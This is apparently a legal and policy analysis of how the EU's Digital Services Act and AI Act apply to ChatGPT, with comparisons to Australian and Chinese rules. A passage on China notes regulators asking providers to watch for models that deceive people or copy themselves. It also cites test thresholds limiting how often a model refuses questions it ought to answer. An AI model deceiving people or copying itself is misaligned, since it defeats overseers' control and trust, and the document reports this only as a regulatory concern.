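- the service searches "in principle, all websites", or all websites in one language;
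- it returns results "in any format" in which information related to the request can be found.

Vermeulen and Lemoine argued as early as 2023 that web access would give ChatGPT the second feature (*What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). The words "in principle" allow for gaps. Website owners can keep their pages out of ChatGPT's results, but they can do the same with Google, which indexes about 400 billion documents out of trillions of pages, according to Lorente and Gardhouse. OpenAI does not seem to have resisted the search engine label at the lower level either, because its transparency reports have treated ChatGPT as subject to the general duties of search engines since 2024.

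The European Commission reasons in its full press release that ChatGPT can respond to prompts and queries, "including by searching the web", and is therefore a "hybrid service" that qualifies as a search engine. By calling it "hybrid", the Commission acknowledges that search is only part of the product. People also use ChatGPT to draft letters, translate menus and talk through a divorce. It can do all of this without visiting a website.

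### Conversations without a search

It is unsettled whether the DSA's heavier duties extend to ChatGPT conversations that are not searches. *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* (Stan, 2026) recounts that Politico's reporters concluded the search engine designation leaves these conversations largely uncovered. The DSA should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not when the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for, even though misinformation could appear there just as easily.

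Earlier designations point toward covering only part of a service. The Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging service, Vermeulen and Lemoine note, and it designated WhatsApp in January 2026 because of the 51.7 million people who use its public Channels. In both products, however, users can tell the two parts apart. ChatGPT determines automatically when to run a search, so one conversation may move in and out of the search function several times without the user choosing to.

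The argument for wider coverage relies on the term "related systems" in Article 34 of the DSA, which requires designated companies to assess risks from these systems as well as from their services. The Commission also claims, in its press release, the power to investigate related systems, but the DSA does not define the term. In *Digital Services Act as AI governance*, Yaşar (2026) found good reasons to apply it to Grok, the social network X's chatbot, which the Commission began investigating in January 2026. Users open Grok from within X and can post its pictures there directly, and the company that develops it also owns the network.

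ChatGPT's chat function meets those criteria even more clearly, because chat and search share one text box and one conversation history. A risk assessment that covered only searches would also be of little use, because a false claim about a polling station affects a voter in the same way whether or not ChatGPT consulted a website first. But a related system is included because of its relation to the designated service, so OpenAI could accept that chat affects the risks of search and still deny that it must assess, say, emotional dependence among people who never search.

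### The duties and their starting date

*ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) lists six additional duties. Pinsent Masons adds duties to have a compliance function and disclose data to regulators.

| Duty | What OpenAI has to do for ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment and mitigation | Assess the four categories of systemic risk every year and before major new features, then take measures tailored to what it finds |
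| Independent audit | Submit to an outside audit every year |
| Compliance function | Set up a compliance team that is independent of the rest of its operations |
| Researcher access | Give vetted researchers data for work on systemic risks, and let others use data that is publicly accessible on the interface |
| Advertising repository | Publish each advertisement with its advertiser, period, targeting and reach, and keep it available for a year after its last appearance |
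| Recommendations | Offer at least one recommender option that does not use profiling |
| Moderation reports | Report publicly on content moderation twice a year |
| Data for regulators | Supply data on request to the Commission and Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán |

The fine for a breach can reach six per cent of worldwide annual turnover. These duties come on top of OpenAI's duties under the AI Act.

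Legislators wrote most of the list with feeds and result pages in mind, and some of it fits chatbots awkwardly. Bassini asks when a chatbot contains a recommender system. If adapting an answer to a user's earlier conversations counts as recommending, OpenAI has to offer a version of ChatGPT that doesn't do this, which would affect its business model. The rule on early risk assessments is also difficult to apply because, as Slaughter and May observes, AI companies change their models and features much faster than older services do and have little guidance on how to assess each change.

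The advertising duty is easier to apply, and it is timely. OpenAI began showing advertisements to European users of its free and cheapest plans in August 2026. It initially chose them by the topic of the conversation, the user's general location and device type. A public archive will let outsiders see which advertisers are targeting which topics.

The duty to provide access to data may prove the most valuable of these. Vermeulen and Lemoine give the example of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that is using the vetted-researcher route to study whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Researchers could use the same route to find out which publishers ChatGPT cites and which it omits. Researchers who rely on publicly accessible data will have less to work with for chatbots than for social networks, because most chatbot conversations are private.

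The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows "four months, i.e. by January 2027" before the duties begin. Four months from 31 August run to the end of December, which is the date PPC Land gives. Hajdari gives the end of November 2026, as does MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), a summary published on the morning of the announcement, but that is a month too early. In early December 2026, ChatGPT therefore still had only the general duties of a search engine.

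### Whether a chatbot hosts its answers

The designation rests on the search definition, but many of the DSA's other rules depend on hosting, which means storing information "provided by, and at the request of," a user. On a plain reading, a chatbot's answer does not meet the first condition, because the model produces the text, even though the user requests it. Philipp Hacker and his co-authors made this point in a 2023 paper that Lorente and Gardhouse quote. The paper also relied on a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, under which a company can lose its status as a neutral host by promoting what its users have posted. If promoting users' posts is too much involvement, generating the text must be too.

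Lorente and Gardhouse accept this for answers, then turn to prompts, which users plainly provide. ChatGPT must store prompts to carry on a conversation, and people return to old conversations to continue them, so Lorente and Gardhouse argue that anyone who types a prompt implicitly asks for storage. They find support in the recitals, which use the phrase "direct request" when a user wants material spread to the public but use no such strong wording for storage.

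Their better example is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a paying user builds from instructions and uploaded files. The builder deliberately stores this material there and expects it to stay. Many custom GPTs are also open to any registered user, which in their view makes ChatGPT, to that extent, an online platform as well as a host. Ordinary conversations do not meet the platform definition. A user can share one through a link, but ChatGPT has no public gallery where strangers could find it.

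The argument about prompts is sound, but it covers only what users submit, and in most conversations the harmful material would be in the output. In the case of the man who asks a chatbot for a nude picture of a colleague, the service would host the clothed photograph and the written request. The harmful item is the new picture, and according to the paper, generated output is not hosted information. Custom GPTs are a firmer basis for platform duties, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how many people in the EU use them, so the Commission could not have designated ChatGPT as a very large platform on that ground without new figures.

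Stan adds a reason for the Commission to avoid the platform category. Platform law shields companies from liability because the content comes from users, and calling ChatGPT a platform might have implied that its answers are third-party material too. The danger is smaller than this suggests, since the DSA separates its risk duties from its liability exemption. A company can be required to assess the risks of its whole service and still be fully liable for material it produced itself. But a defendant would certainly have used the platform label in court, and that argument is harder to make under the search category.

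### Whether a generated answer is a search result

When ChatGPT does search the web, the argument for calling it a search engine is strong. *Searching for Answers* (Schaal, Lenner and Akinyemi, Verfassungsblog, 2026) emphasises that Article 3(j) does not require a list of links. A chatbot reads the relevant pages on the user's behalf, and its summary is a result in another format. Google and Bing now put generated summaries above their own links, and no one suggests that they have stopped being search engines. The post also cites the Commission's December 2025 decision to fine X €120 million, in which the Commission considered substance over form when deciding who counted as the "provider" of a service. It noted in February 2026 that no court had yet interpreted Article 3(j) for generative AI.

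Bassini accepts that the definition is neutral about format but sees a problem in its opening words, which limit it to intermediary services. An intermediary is supposed to be neutral toward other people's content. Google shows a sentence from a newspaper and links to the source, whereas ChatGPT writes its own sentence, which may draw on several newspapers and contain an error. Bassini places the legal boundary somewhere between compiling other people's content and editing it.

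The statute makes this harder to resolve because it does not specify which of its three types of intermediary a search engine is. During the negotiations, the Council of the EU wanted to list search engines expressly and give them the liability exemption for caching, but the final text did not include this. Lorente and Gardhouse conclude that search engines must be hosts, since they store users' queries to personalise results. Schaal and her co-authors reason similarly from the feedback that chatbots store. If so, a search engine is an intermediary because it stores information about its users, regardless of where the words in its answers come from. The reasoning is somewhat strained, but it would apply to Google as much as to ChatGPT, and the Commission has supervised Google Search on this basis since 2023.

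The case is much weaker for answers that draw on training alone. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that these answers meet the same need as a search. Training compresses a large part of the internet into the model's parameters, and they cite research in which simple mathematical operations on a model's internal state recovered particular facts, much as a search engine looks up an entry in its index. They say that excluding such answers would put form above substance.

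The wording of the DSA weighs against treating a model that works only from its parameters as a search engine. Article 3(j) refers to searches of websites, and such a model searches none. Article 3(q), which defines the users of a search engine, refers to information that the service has indexed, and the authors concede that nobody can trace a trained model's knowledge to specific sources. The functional test is also too broad, because it would cover a digital encyclopaedia, which answers questions on almost any subject but which nobody would call a search engine for the whole web. The AI Act recital that supporters cite describes a chatbot that "performs searches" before it answers, so it supports designation only for the search function. The case for designating the rest of the service depends on the argument about related systems.

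### Australia's codes for AI services

The difficulty over definitions comes from the EU's drafting, not from content law itself. Australia regulates AI chatbots through online safety codes and has no statute for frontier models. Under its Online Safety Act of 2021, industry bodies draft a code for each part of the internet industry. The national regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, registers the code if it protects the public well enough, and can impose a binding standard if the code does not.

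In 2023 the Commissioner asked for a new draft of the search engine code because Microsoft and Google were adding generative AI to their search engines. The revised code, in force since March 2024, covers both AI-generated material and search results. A standard that took effect in December 2024 covers platforms that distribute AI models, as well as services whose generative AI could produce the most serious material, such as child sexual abuse images. Further codes followed in March 2026, and operators of companion chatbots must now keep children away from sexual conversations and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating, if necessary by checking users' ages. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million.

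The Commissioner can also send companies notices demanding information. Four providers of companion chatbots, including Character.AI, received such notices in October 2025. Slaughter and May mentions a similar notice to Roblox about grooming and other dangers to children.

These Australian rules identify an AI service by what it can generate, so officials do not need to determine whether a chatbot hosts its answers or searches all websites, and the rules apply to a companion app with 50,000 users. The UK's Online Safety Act, by contrast, does not cover some one-to-one chatbots.

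In September 2024 the Australian government proposed going further, with mandatory guardrails for high-risk AI that would also have applied to general-purpose models. Its National AI Plan of December 2025 instead relied on existing laws and added an AI Safety Institute to test models and advise regulators. Australia's binding rules on AI content are more specific than the EU's, but they are organised around kinds of material. A model could break into a hospital's network without producing anything that a content code would classify.

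### Dangerous capabilities before release

The main objection to relying on content law is that it applies too late. The DSA's duties cover services that the public can use, so they do not reach the cases that supporters of a separate safety law start with, such as the theft of a model during internal tests. The DSA also does not give the Commission power over a developer's decision to publish a model for anyone to download. Yaşar describes AI safety as the focus of the AI Act, and the DSA as a law about intermediaries and other people's content.

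Content law does cover some of these dangers. Public security is one of the DSA's compulsory risk categories, and Lorente and Gardhouse list help with phishing and biological threats among ChatGPT's risks in that category. The duty to assess major new features before launch can also cover such help. Yaşar argues that where the chatbot counts as part of the service or as a related system, the company may have to add safeguards to the model itself, because the DSA's examples of mitigation include testing and adapting algorithmic systems. A content regulator could then require changes to a model already in use.

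But all of this depends on a service's popularity. Suppose two companies have equally capable models, and one runs a chatbot with 159 million European users while the other sells access to 300 biotechnology firms. The second company may pose the greater biological risk because its customers have laboratories, yet it has no duty under the DSA to assess that risk. The AI Act's Code of Practice also covers in detail how to draw out a model's hidden abilities and protect its parameters from theft, which the DSA does not address.

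Abiri concedes much of this by crediting risk-based AI law with preventing crises in national security and public health. EU legislators also seem to have expected that content law would miss some risks. Recital 118 of the AI Act sets out a presumption in favour of models inside designated services, but the presumption ends when significant systemic risks appear that the DSA does not cover.

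## The case for assessing model and platform risks together

A company that builds an AI model into a very large platform can complete two careful risk assessments, one under each EU law, without examining what the combination does. Suppose the model's testers find that it will make fake nudes from photographs of people if a user asks. Many weaker models do the same, so the testers decide that the risk is not specific to the most advanced models and set it aside. The platform's risk team studies what users upload and how fast it spreads, and assumes that making a fake nude takes some effort and a separate tool. Then the company puts an AI editing button under every photograph on the network. Users can now make a fake nude of anyone pictured there in seconds and share it with one more tap, a risk that neither assessment examined.

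Hacker and colleagues describe the sexual images that X's chatbot Grok produced at scale as a nearly perfect example of the harm that can follow when a model is joined to a platform. The case shows why someone should be responsible for assessing the two together. It doesn't prove that a joint assessment would have prevented the harm, since a company can ignore a joint report just as it can ignore separate ones.

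Hacker and colleagues base their argument on finance, where the term "systemic risk" comes from. One bank's failure is an individual risk. It becomes systemic if it sets off failures at other banks, as local collapses did in the 1930s, until the financial system itself breaks down. According to decades of financial research, the danger lies in the connections between banks, so an inspector who examines each bank alone can miss it. Hacker and colleagues therefore consider it a mistake to define systemic risk by the abilities of single AI models.

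### Four criteria and four levels

From definitions in finance, nuclear safety and the study of complex systems, Hacker and colleagues derive four criteria for a systemic risk:

- Scale and scope: the harm affects a large part of a system, not a few people in it.
- Collective harm: the damage exceeds the sum of individual losses, as when people stop trusting the evidence presented in court.
- Irreversibility: a later correction may not undo the harm.
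- Complexity: connections between the parts let a failure cascade in ways that nobody can fully predict.

They then distinguish four levels at which such a risk can arise.

| Level | How the failure spreads | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single model | Many products depend on one model and share its faults | One model's bias reaches employers and lenders at the same time |
| Several models | Models with similar training data or designs fail together | Financial firms' models react alike and worsen a market fall |
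| Model with platform | The platform amplifies what the model produces, sometimes in a feedback loop | Grok's sexual images on X |
| Model with institution | A public body or financial firm builds a model into important decisions | Predictive policing software repeats past bias in deciding where to send officers |

The AI Act's duties for advanced models are best suited to risks from a single model, and the DSA's duties are suited to risks that arise where a model and a platform meet. Combining the two assessments would still miss failures across several models. No company can see from its own tests that four competitors' models share a weakness, so a regulator would have to compare the results.

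### Why the DSA's concept comes out ahead

The AI Act limits systemic risk to risks that are specific to the most advanced models and have a significant impact on the EU market. Hacker and colleagues prefer the DSA's concept of systemic risk because it has neither restriction. They test both laws, and their own criteria, on three disputed cases.

| Risk | DSA | AI Act's rules for advanced models | Their own criteria |
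|---|---|---|---|
| Large-scale discrimination | Covered expressly | Covered, in their view, though the evidence on model size is mixed | Systemic |
| False answers, or "hallucinations" | Covered if a designated service uses generative AI | Doubtful | Systemic if widespread |
| Climate and environmental damage | Covered indirectly, through health and fundamental rights | Covered, in their view, because the most advanced models use disproportionate energy | Systemic |

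The laws differ most on false answers. Hacker and colleagues cite one study that measured hallucination rates of 40 per cent for GPT-3.5 and 29 per cent for GPT-4. Both models are long out of date, but the legal argument rests on the direction of change. If better models make fewer errors, it is hard to call errors a risk "specific" to the best ones. The three see only a narrow argument for doing so. An advanced model's mistakes may be better written and come with plausible sources, so readers may be more likely to act on them.

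All three test cases meet the framework's criteria, so they don't show which risks would fail. The criteria do exclude isolated errors, such as a wrong birthday. They would probably exclude even the case of a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT falsely connected to child murder, if such cases remain exceptional. But the criteria have no numerical thresholds and do not rank the risks that pass. A regulator could use the framework to decide which risks to list, but would need something else to decide which to examine first.

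Their reform proposals would separate the question of what counts as a systemic risk from the question of which developers must address it, which the AI Act combines. Legislators would remove the references to the most advanced models and to market impact from the definition. They could still limit the heavier duties to some developers, based on computing power, benchmark results, release date or company size. This would be an open choice to spare small firms or concentrate enforcement, and would not imply that other developers' models are harmless. Until the law changes, guidelines or a new recital could state that "market impact" includes effects on fundamental rights. Assessments under both laws would also have to address collective harms explicitly, especially where a model is part of a platform.

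### The three steps in a search engine

"Reciprocal risk analysis" is a method for assessing such combinations that Hacker developed in a 2024 study for the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation. The foundation's summary, *Implementation of the AI Act*, describes coordinating platform and AI risks as a major challenge. The analysis has three steps, which can be illustrated with a search engine that puts an AI-written answer above its links. Suppose a user asks whether two common medicines are safe to take together, and the answer wrongly says yes.

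1. The company returns to its DSA assessment and asks how the AI feature changes each risk already there. Before, the main danger to public health was that a bad page might rank highly, but the user would probably see other pages that contradicted it. Now a single paragraph stands in for the comparison. Hacker and colleagues insist that the company treat AI as something that may alter every category of risk. Adding one more entry for the new feature would not be enough.
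2. The company takes the model's test results and asks what they mean in this setting. Suppose the model gets one medical question in 1,000 wrong, which might look excellent in a laboratory. If the search engine shows 20 million medical answers a day, 20,000 of them will be wrong. Many of the people asking are ill or caring for someone who is. The test questions should therefore resemble real searches, including misspelt ones and those in the EU's smaller languages.
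3. The company looks for risks that exist only because it has joined the two. A health website may copy the wrong answer. The search engine indexes the website, and the model later finds the page and cites it as support. A test of the model without live search would not reveal this loop, and neither would a review of the search index without the model.

The remedies also change. To reduce bias in a model on its own, a developer might use more varied training data and filter the output. When the model is on a platform, according to Hacker and colleagues, the company may also have to stop its recommender system from concentrating biased output on vulnerable people, even if users then spend less time on the platform. In the medical example, the search engine could switch off generated answers to questions about drug interactions and show only links.

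A thorough DSA assessment should find much of this anyway, since Article 34 covers the design and functioning of the whole service. The joint method adds most when two companies are involved. A company that licenses the model for its search engine may never see the developer's test results, and the developer may not know what people ask the search engine. Where one company owns both the model and the search engine, the method mainly helps by making its two teams talk to each other. Hacker and colleagues describe the method but don't report a trial of it, so it is unknown how many additional risks it would find.

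The AI Act presumes that a DSA assessment also covers an embedded model. In the authors' view, this presumption is defensible only if the assessment actually examines the model and platform together.

### How alike the two laws are

A joint assessment would be easier if "systemic risk" meant roughly the same thing in both laws. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, argues that the two laws are close enough to count as a single regulatory approach. The DSA's list of risks is open to additions, and the AI Act's definition, though it looks closed, includes negative effects on "society as a whole", which can cover almost anything. Palumbo also thinks the AI Act's reference to the EU market may make little practical difference, because legislators based both laws on the EU's power to regulate its internal market. If a court agreed,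 one of the two restrictions that Hacker and colleagues criticise would matter much less. In Palumbo's view, the laws also single out very capable models and very large platforms for the same reason, that other parts of society now depend on them as infrastructure.

The word "systemic" is ambiguous. A systemic risk could be one that comes from a large technical system, or one that threatens a system society needs, such as elections. Palumbo includes both meanings, reasoning that a new legal category would be pointless if it covered only the ordinary risks of a large product. But there is no accepted theory of which social systems the laws protect or how digital products damage them. Fundamental rights, for example, belong to individuals, and neither law specifies how many violations, or of what kind, add up to a systemic risk.

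Combining the assessments would not remove this uncertainty. Hacker and colleagues cite a "convergence problem" described by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario. A computer scientist, a sociologist and a lawyer may give legitimate but incompatible descriptions of the same risk, and neither the company nor the regulator has a principled way to choose between them. The laws also prescribe different procedures. MediaLaws' *Two pillars, one ecosystem* reports that an October 2025 study for the European Parliament found it unclear how far an assessment under one law can satisfy the other. The study recommends joint guidance from the supervisory authorities first and targeted changes to the legislation later.

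### Who decides what the vague terms mean

Some scholars worry more about the power that both laws give to companies and the European Commission than about gaps between the laws. Palumbo (2025), in *Systemic Risk Management and the Constitutional Limits of Delegating Political Discretion*, bases this concern on constitutional law. Under a line of cases that began with *Meroni v High Authority* in 1958, EU legislators may delegate decisions that a court can check against objective criteria, but not broad political choices between conflicting values. In a later case about surveillance of the EU's sea borders, the Court of Justice held that rules allowing guards to seize ships and apprehend people needed the legislature's involvement because they seriously interfered with fundamental rights.

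Palumbo applies this reasoning to duties such as protecting "civic discourse". When a platform finds that a false but lawful story is circulating, it could reduce the story's visibility, label it or leave it alone, and people with different political views will disagree about which is right. The company decides under the Commission's supervision, although neither of them is the EU's legislature. Palumbo concludes that delegating this choice is incompatible with the EU treaties.

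The legislature did set limits in the DSA, which requires measures to be reasonable, proportionate and attentive to fundamental rights. Palumbo argues that these requirements allow stricter measures the more serious a risk seems, and that the same people judge the risk and choose the measure. The Court has never applied its delegation cases to this kind of law, so the conclusion remains a prediction. Palumbo also discusses a narrower reading of the DSA, under which the Commission cannot demand new restrictions on particular kinds of lawful content. That reading would remove part of the problem, though a company might still choose to restrict such content.

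Griffin (2025), in *The Politics of Risk in the Digital Services Act*, describes risk management as a political contest in which groups try to shape the process to suit their interests and ideologies. Correia de Carvalho (2025), in *It will be what we want it to be*, identifies two main worries in the literature. The first is that companies have wide discretion and know more than their supervisors, and the second is that risk assessment is poor at predicting harms that are hard to measure.

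A joint assessment could make the problem of discretion worse. When a platform hides a post, the post still exists, and its author may notice and complain. But if a developer trains a model to avoid a subject, every product built on that model may avoid it too, and nobody can point to a deleted item. If terms such as "civic discourse" guide how developers train models as well as how platforms moderate posts, whoever interprets those terms gains influence over both.

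### China's combined regime

China regulates the content and the technical safety of public AI services together. On 10 July 2023, the Cyberspace Administration of China, which also supervises online content, and six other central regulators issued interim measures on generative AI (Library of Congress, *China*, 2023). Article 1 lists the aims as national security, the public interest, and the rights of citizens and organisations (Digital Policy Alert, *China*, unofficial translation). The measures apply to services that offer generated text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China.

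Several articles of China's generative AI rules deal with models and content together, whereas EU law separates them. Article 4 requires providers to uphold "core socialist values" and also covers discrimination, intellectual property, privacy and accuracy. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as a producer of online content, so Chinese officials need not ask whether a chatbot merely hosts its answers. Under Article 14, a provider that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it and report to the authorities. The provider must also correct the problem, which can mean training the model further, even if the model gave only one illegal answer.

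Article 17 also requires any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures call this a filing, but it has worked much like a licence, because companies have waited for the regulator to accept their filings before opening chatbots to the public.

The details are in a national standard, State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), which took effect on 1 November 2025. The Chinese word *ānquán* in its title can mean either "safety" or "security", as CSET explains in a translator's note. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it gives practical content to the binding measures. It grew out of a technical document of February 2024 that names more than 30 risks, according to CSET's *Translation Snapshot*. A draft companion standard on training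 data, also translated by CSET, groups the risks under four headings:

- content that violates socialist core values;
- discriminatory content;
- commercial violations;
- violations of other people's legitimate rights and interests.

The 2024 document sets tests based on such a list. A provider should reject a source of training data if more than five per cent of it is illegal or harmful. The finished model should refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it ought to refuse, and no more than five per cent of those it ought to answer. The same procedure therefore covers the training data, the model's answers and how often the model is too cautious.

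China's rules have wider coverage than the EU's in one respect, because they don't depend on a model being trained with 10^25 operations or a platform having 45 million users. If a man in China asks a small company's chatbot for a nude picture of a colleague, the company is responsible for the picture before anyone posts it, and must correct the model as well as stop the output. But the interim measures apply only to services offered to the public, so they don't cover a laboratory that develops a dangerous model and uses it only internally.

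The drawback of assessing the two together is political control over what models can say. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* finds that the prohibitions in a draft of the requirements largely match China's existing rules for online content and are sometimes more detailed. Censorship of posts now extends to training data and to the decision to release a model. The prohibitions cover material that incites subversion or damages the country's image, and these terms are broad enough to include ordinary criticism of the government. A company cannot launch a model that discusses politics too freely, even if it has excellent safeguards against bias and privacy violations.

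China's government censored the internet long before it regulated chatbots, and it could have censored chatbots through two separate laws. The combined regime is therefore poor evidence that joint assessment leads to censorship. But it shows how useful a single approval before release can be to a government that wants to censor, because the regulator can attach political conditions to a permission that every company needs.

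### One regulator and too many risks

Critics of a joint approach can argue that one authority shouldn't do both jobs, because a regulator that can delay a model on safety grounds could use that threat to obtain concessions on how the model answers questions about migration or a war. Supporters can reply that a joint assessment doesn't require a joint regulator, and that in the EU the Commission already supervises systemic risks under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. But the second reply also supports the critics' concern, because it means power is already concentrated even without a joint assessment. Limiting what regulators can do with the findings would be a more convincing safeguard. Legislators could allow a regulator to hold back a model for a severe risk, such as help with biological weapons, but rule out any delay based on lawful opinions in its answers.

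A wide assessment may also draw attention away from extreme risks. Few people can test whether a model helps an amateur make a pathogen, and they will have less time to do so if they must also contribute to chapters on climate, discrimination and search results. China's rules offer some support for this worry. The 2024 document instructs providers to watch for models that deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons, but only in a general passage outside the list of risks to be tested. Zou and Zhang describe the 2023 measures as concerned particularly with the safety and security of information content. But this emphasis may reflect the government's priorities more than the combined format.

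Those drafting the EU's Code of Practice faced the same choice between focusing on extreme dangers and focusing on harms to fundamental rights. The reforms proposed by Hacker and colleagues partly resolve it, because a broad definition of systemic risk can coexist with narrow duties for particular developers. Biology specialists could keep running their own tests while others examine the platform. But management still has to read the whole report and pay for the remedies, and a long list of problems makes it easier to fix the cheapest ones first.

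The argument for joint assessment is strongest for harms that grow with the size of the audience, such as sexual images, false medical answers and election rumours. It is much weaker for a biological attack, where one capable user is enough and a platform's reach adds little. A joint assessment would therefore have to supplement the model's safety tests, which the developer needs to finish before knowing which platforms will use the model.

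## Whether a workable line can be drawn

A company that releases an AI product needs to know in advance which law governs a given problem, and a person who suffers harm needs someone to be answerable for it. A line between AI safety law and online content law is workable if it meets both needs. Four cases can put the possible lines to the test:

- Sexual deepfakes: a man gets a chatbot to turn a colleague's photograph into a nude picture.
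- Election manipulation: a political group has a model write 50,000 messages, each fitted to one voter's worries, and posts them from fake accounts.
- Advice on self-harm: a companion chatbot encourages a distressed user to injure himself.
- Dangerous technical information: a model helps an amateur work toward a biological weapon.

### Kind of harm

The most familiar line assigns physical catastrophe to safety law and harmful speech to content law. It works well for a biological attack planned with a model's help, because the attack could happen even if only the attacker read the model's answers.

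Election manipulation falls under both AI safety law and online content law. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to assess harmful manipulation, and the DSA requires very large services to assess negative effects on elections. Hacker and colleagues note that the two provisions partly overlap. The European Commission has so far relied mainly on content law to address election manipulation. Its *Targeted consultation on the draft revised election guidelines* concerns the steps that very large platforms and search engines should take against generative AI and information manipulation. Those guidelines do not apply to a developer that sold its model to the political group but runs no such service itself.

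Self-harm is awkward as well, since the injury is physical but comes about through a conversation.

### Developer or service

Legislators could instead apply safety law to the company that trains the model and content law to the company that runs the service. This works for the 50,000 messages because each company has tools the other lacks. The developer can train its model to refuse to mass-produce deception, and can close the account of a customer who asks for it. The social network can find the fake accounts and stop recommending their posts.

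The line fails when one company both develops a model and runs the product built on it. Suppose such a company's companion chatbot encouraged a user to injure himself. The cause may have been the model's training, the instructions the company wrote for the chatbot, the system losing track of what the user had said earlier, or the company not knowing his age. An investigator would have to look at all four possible causes together, but the line would put the training under one law and the rest under the other.

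It also fails when there is no service. If a man downloads an image model and runs it on his own computer, there is no company to refuse his request or read a complaint about him.

### Before release or after publication

If the line were drawn by stage, safety law would apply until a model is released, and content law would apply once content is published. This suits a model that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

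Dividing the laws by stage leaves a gap between the release of a system and the publication of its output. The chatbot makes the nude picture after the company has released the system, and if the man keeps the picture to himself, nobody publishes it. Conversations about self-harm usually fall in the same gap. Legislators can close it by extending safety law to how a released system behaves or by extending content law to private answers, but then the stage no longer determines which law applies.

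"Release" is also vague when a chatbot stays on the company's servers. The company may change the model, its instructions and its filters several times a month. If every change counts as a release, the period before release never ends.

### Legality of the output

Content law could cover output that is illegal to make or show, and safety law could cover output that is lawful but dangerous. Child sexual abuse material is the easiest case, because EU law obliges member states to punish its production and no consent can make it lawful. Pictures of adults are harder, because two identical nude pictures can differ in legality depending on whether the person shown consented, which a filter cannot detect.

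This line would have a perverse result for elections. Most false political claims are lawful, so they would fall to the authority that tests whether models can help with weapons, and specialists in biology and computer security would end up supervising political debate. The DSA also doesn't follow this line, since most of its compulsory risk categories extend to lawful material.

Legality is no better a guide to which content could contribute to self-harm. The same information about a medicine's dangers, with the same legal status, may help a nurse and harm someone in crisis.

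### Size and capability

The EU already gives companies the heaviest duties based on how many users they have or how many computing operations they used to train a model. Companies can count both, so a line based on size is the easiest to apply in advance. Such a line works reasonably well for the risk that AI helps someone make a biological weapon, because the most advanced models are likely to add most to what an amateur could do alone.

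Sexual deepfakes show its weakness, because making and sharing them takes only an ordinary image model and a small website. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament on 200 websites known for sexual deepfakes, leaked pictures of celebrities and similar material. They found such material linked to 50 members, 46 of them women, or about one in six of the women in the Parliament.

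The headline figure includes more than members who had manipulated sexual pictures live on a site. Only eight members, all women, were in that position. Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudifying app beside the politician's biography or portrait. Other entries were search results that remained after a site had closed or the material was gone.

Shultz and his co-authors conclude that most of the harm occurs on small, often offshore sites, where the DSA's strongest duties do not apply. Their audit alone cannot show that most of it occurs there, because they searched only such sites and did not compare them with large networks. But it shows that the harm can persist well below both of the EU's thresholds.

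### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

Besides using numbers, the AI Act requires in Article 3(65) that a systemic risk be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. Hacker and colleagues distinguish three readings of this requirement, which give very different results for the four cases.

| Reading | Sexual deepfakes | Election manipulation | Advice on self-harm | Dangerous technical information |
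|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk category: only the most advanced models pose this kind of risk | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, because older models already give some help |
| Risk level: the most advanced models pose a markedly higher risk | Probably excluded | Included if the newest models persuade people much better | Excluded unless the newest models make it much worse | Included if the newest models help an attacker much more |
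| Capability present: the most advanced models can do it, and others may too | Included | Included | Included | Included |

A risk that passes must still meet the rest of the definition, including the condition about the EU market.

The risk-level reading depends on a comparison. For a rough calculation, one can write the AI Act's definition of risk as a product:

risk = probability × severity

Suppose an amateur has a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying out a certain attack with an older model's help, and a 1 in 5,000 chance with the newest model's. If the attack would be equally severe in both cases, the risk is 20 times higher and counts as specific to the newest model. Now suppose an older image model produces a convincing nude picture in 95 of 100 attempts, and the newest in 97. This risk has risen by about 2 per cent, so it would not count as specific, even if the pictures had thousands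 of victims and there had been no victims of the attack so far. Hacker and colleagues explicitly say that a high absolute risk is not enough if older models pose roughly the same one.

They base this reading partly on the Act's definition of risk, the Code of Practice and the AI Office's guidelines. Recital 110 also supports it by describing systemic risks as increasing with a model's capabilities, which suggests a difference of degree.

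They argue against the broadest reading by pointing to Article 51, which connects high-impact capabilities with benchmark results and training compute. Those measures would make little sense if every model that generates text or images had such capabilities.

The argument from Article 51 is based on the statute, so it carries more weight than arguments from the voluntary Code or the guidelines, which a court could reject. Recital 110 also gives the other side some support, because its list of risks includes illegal and discriminatory content. Still, a court that chose the broadest reading would have to explain what the word "specific" adds.

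If the risk-level reading is right, the line can move even when the danger has not fallen. Suppose only the two best models can give serious help with a certain attack this year, but twenty cheaper models can next year. The public is then in more danger, but the risk is no longer specific to the most advanced models. A developer could therefore argue that it may drop the risk from its assessment. Hacker and colleagues add that when progress slows and many models perform alike, it becomes unclear which are the most advanced. The Code prevents the worst result for its signatories by naming four risks they must always assess, whatever cheaper models can do.

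### Uncertainty inside the definition

In *Regulating Uncertainty*, Carey (2025) doubts that any reading could make "systemic risk" precise. Legislators added the term late in the negotiations, when they were sure that general-purpose models needed rules but unsure what those models would do. In Carey's view, the term became a stand-in for that ignorance, which the AI Act then wrote permanently into law.

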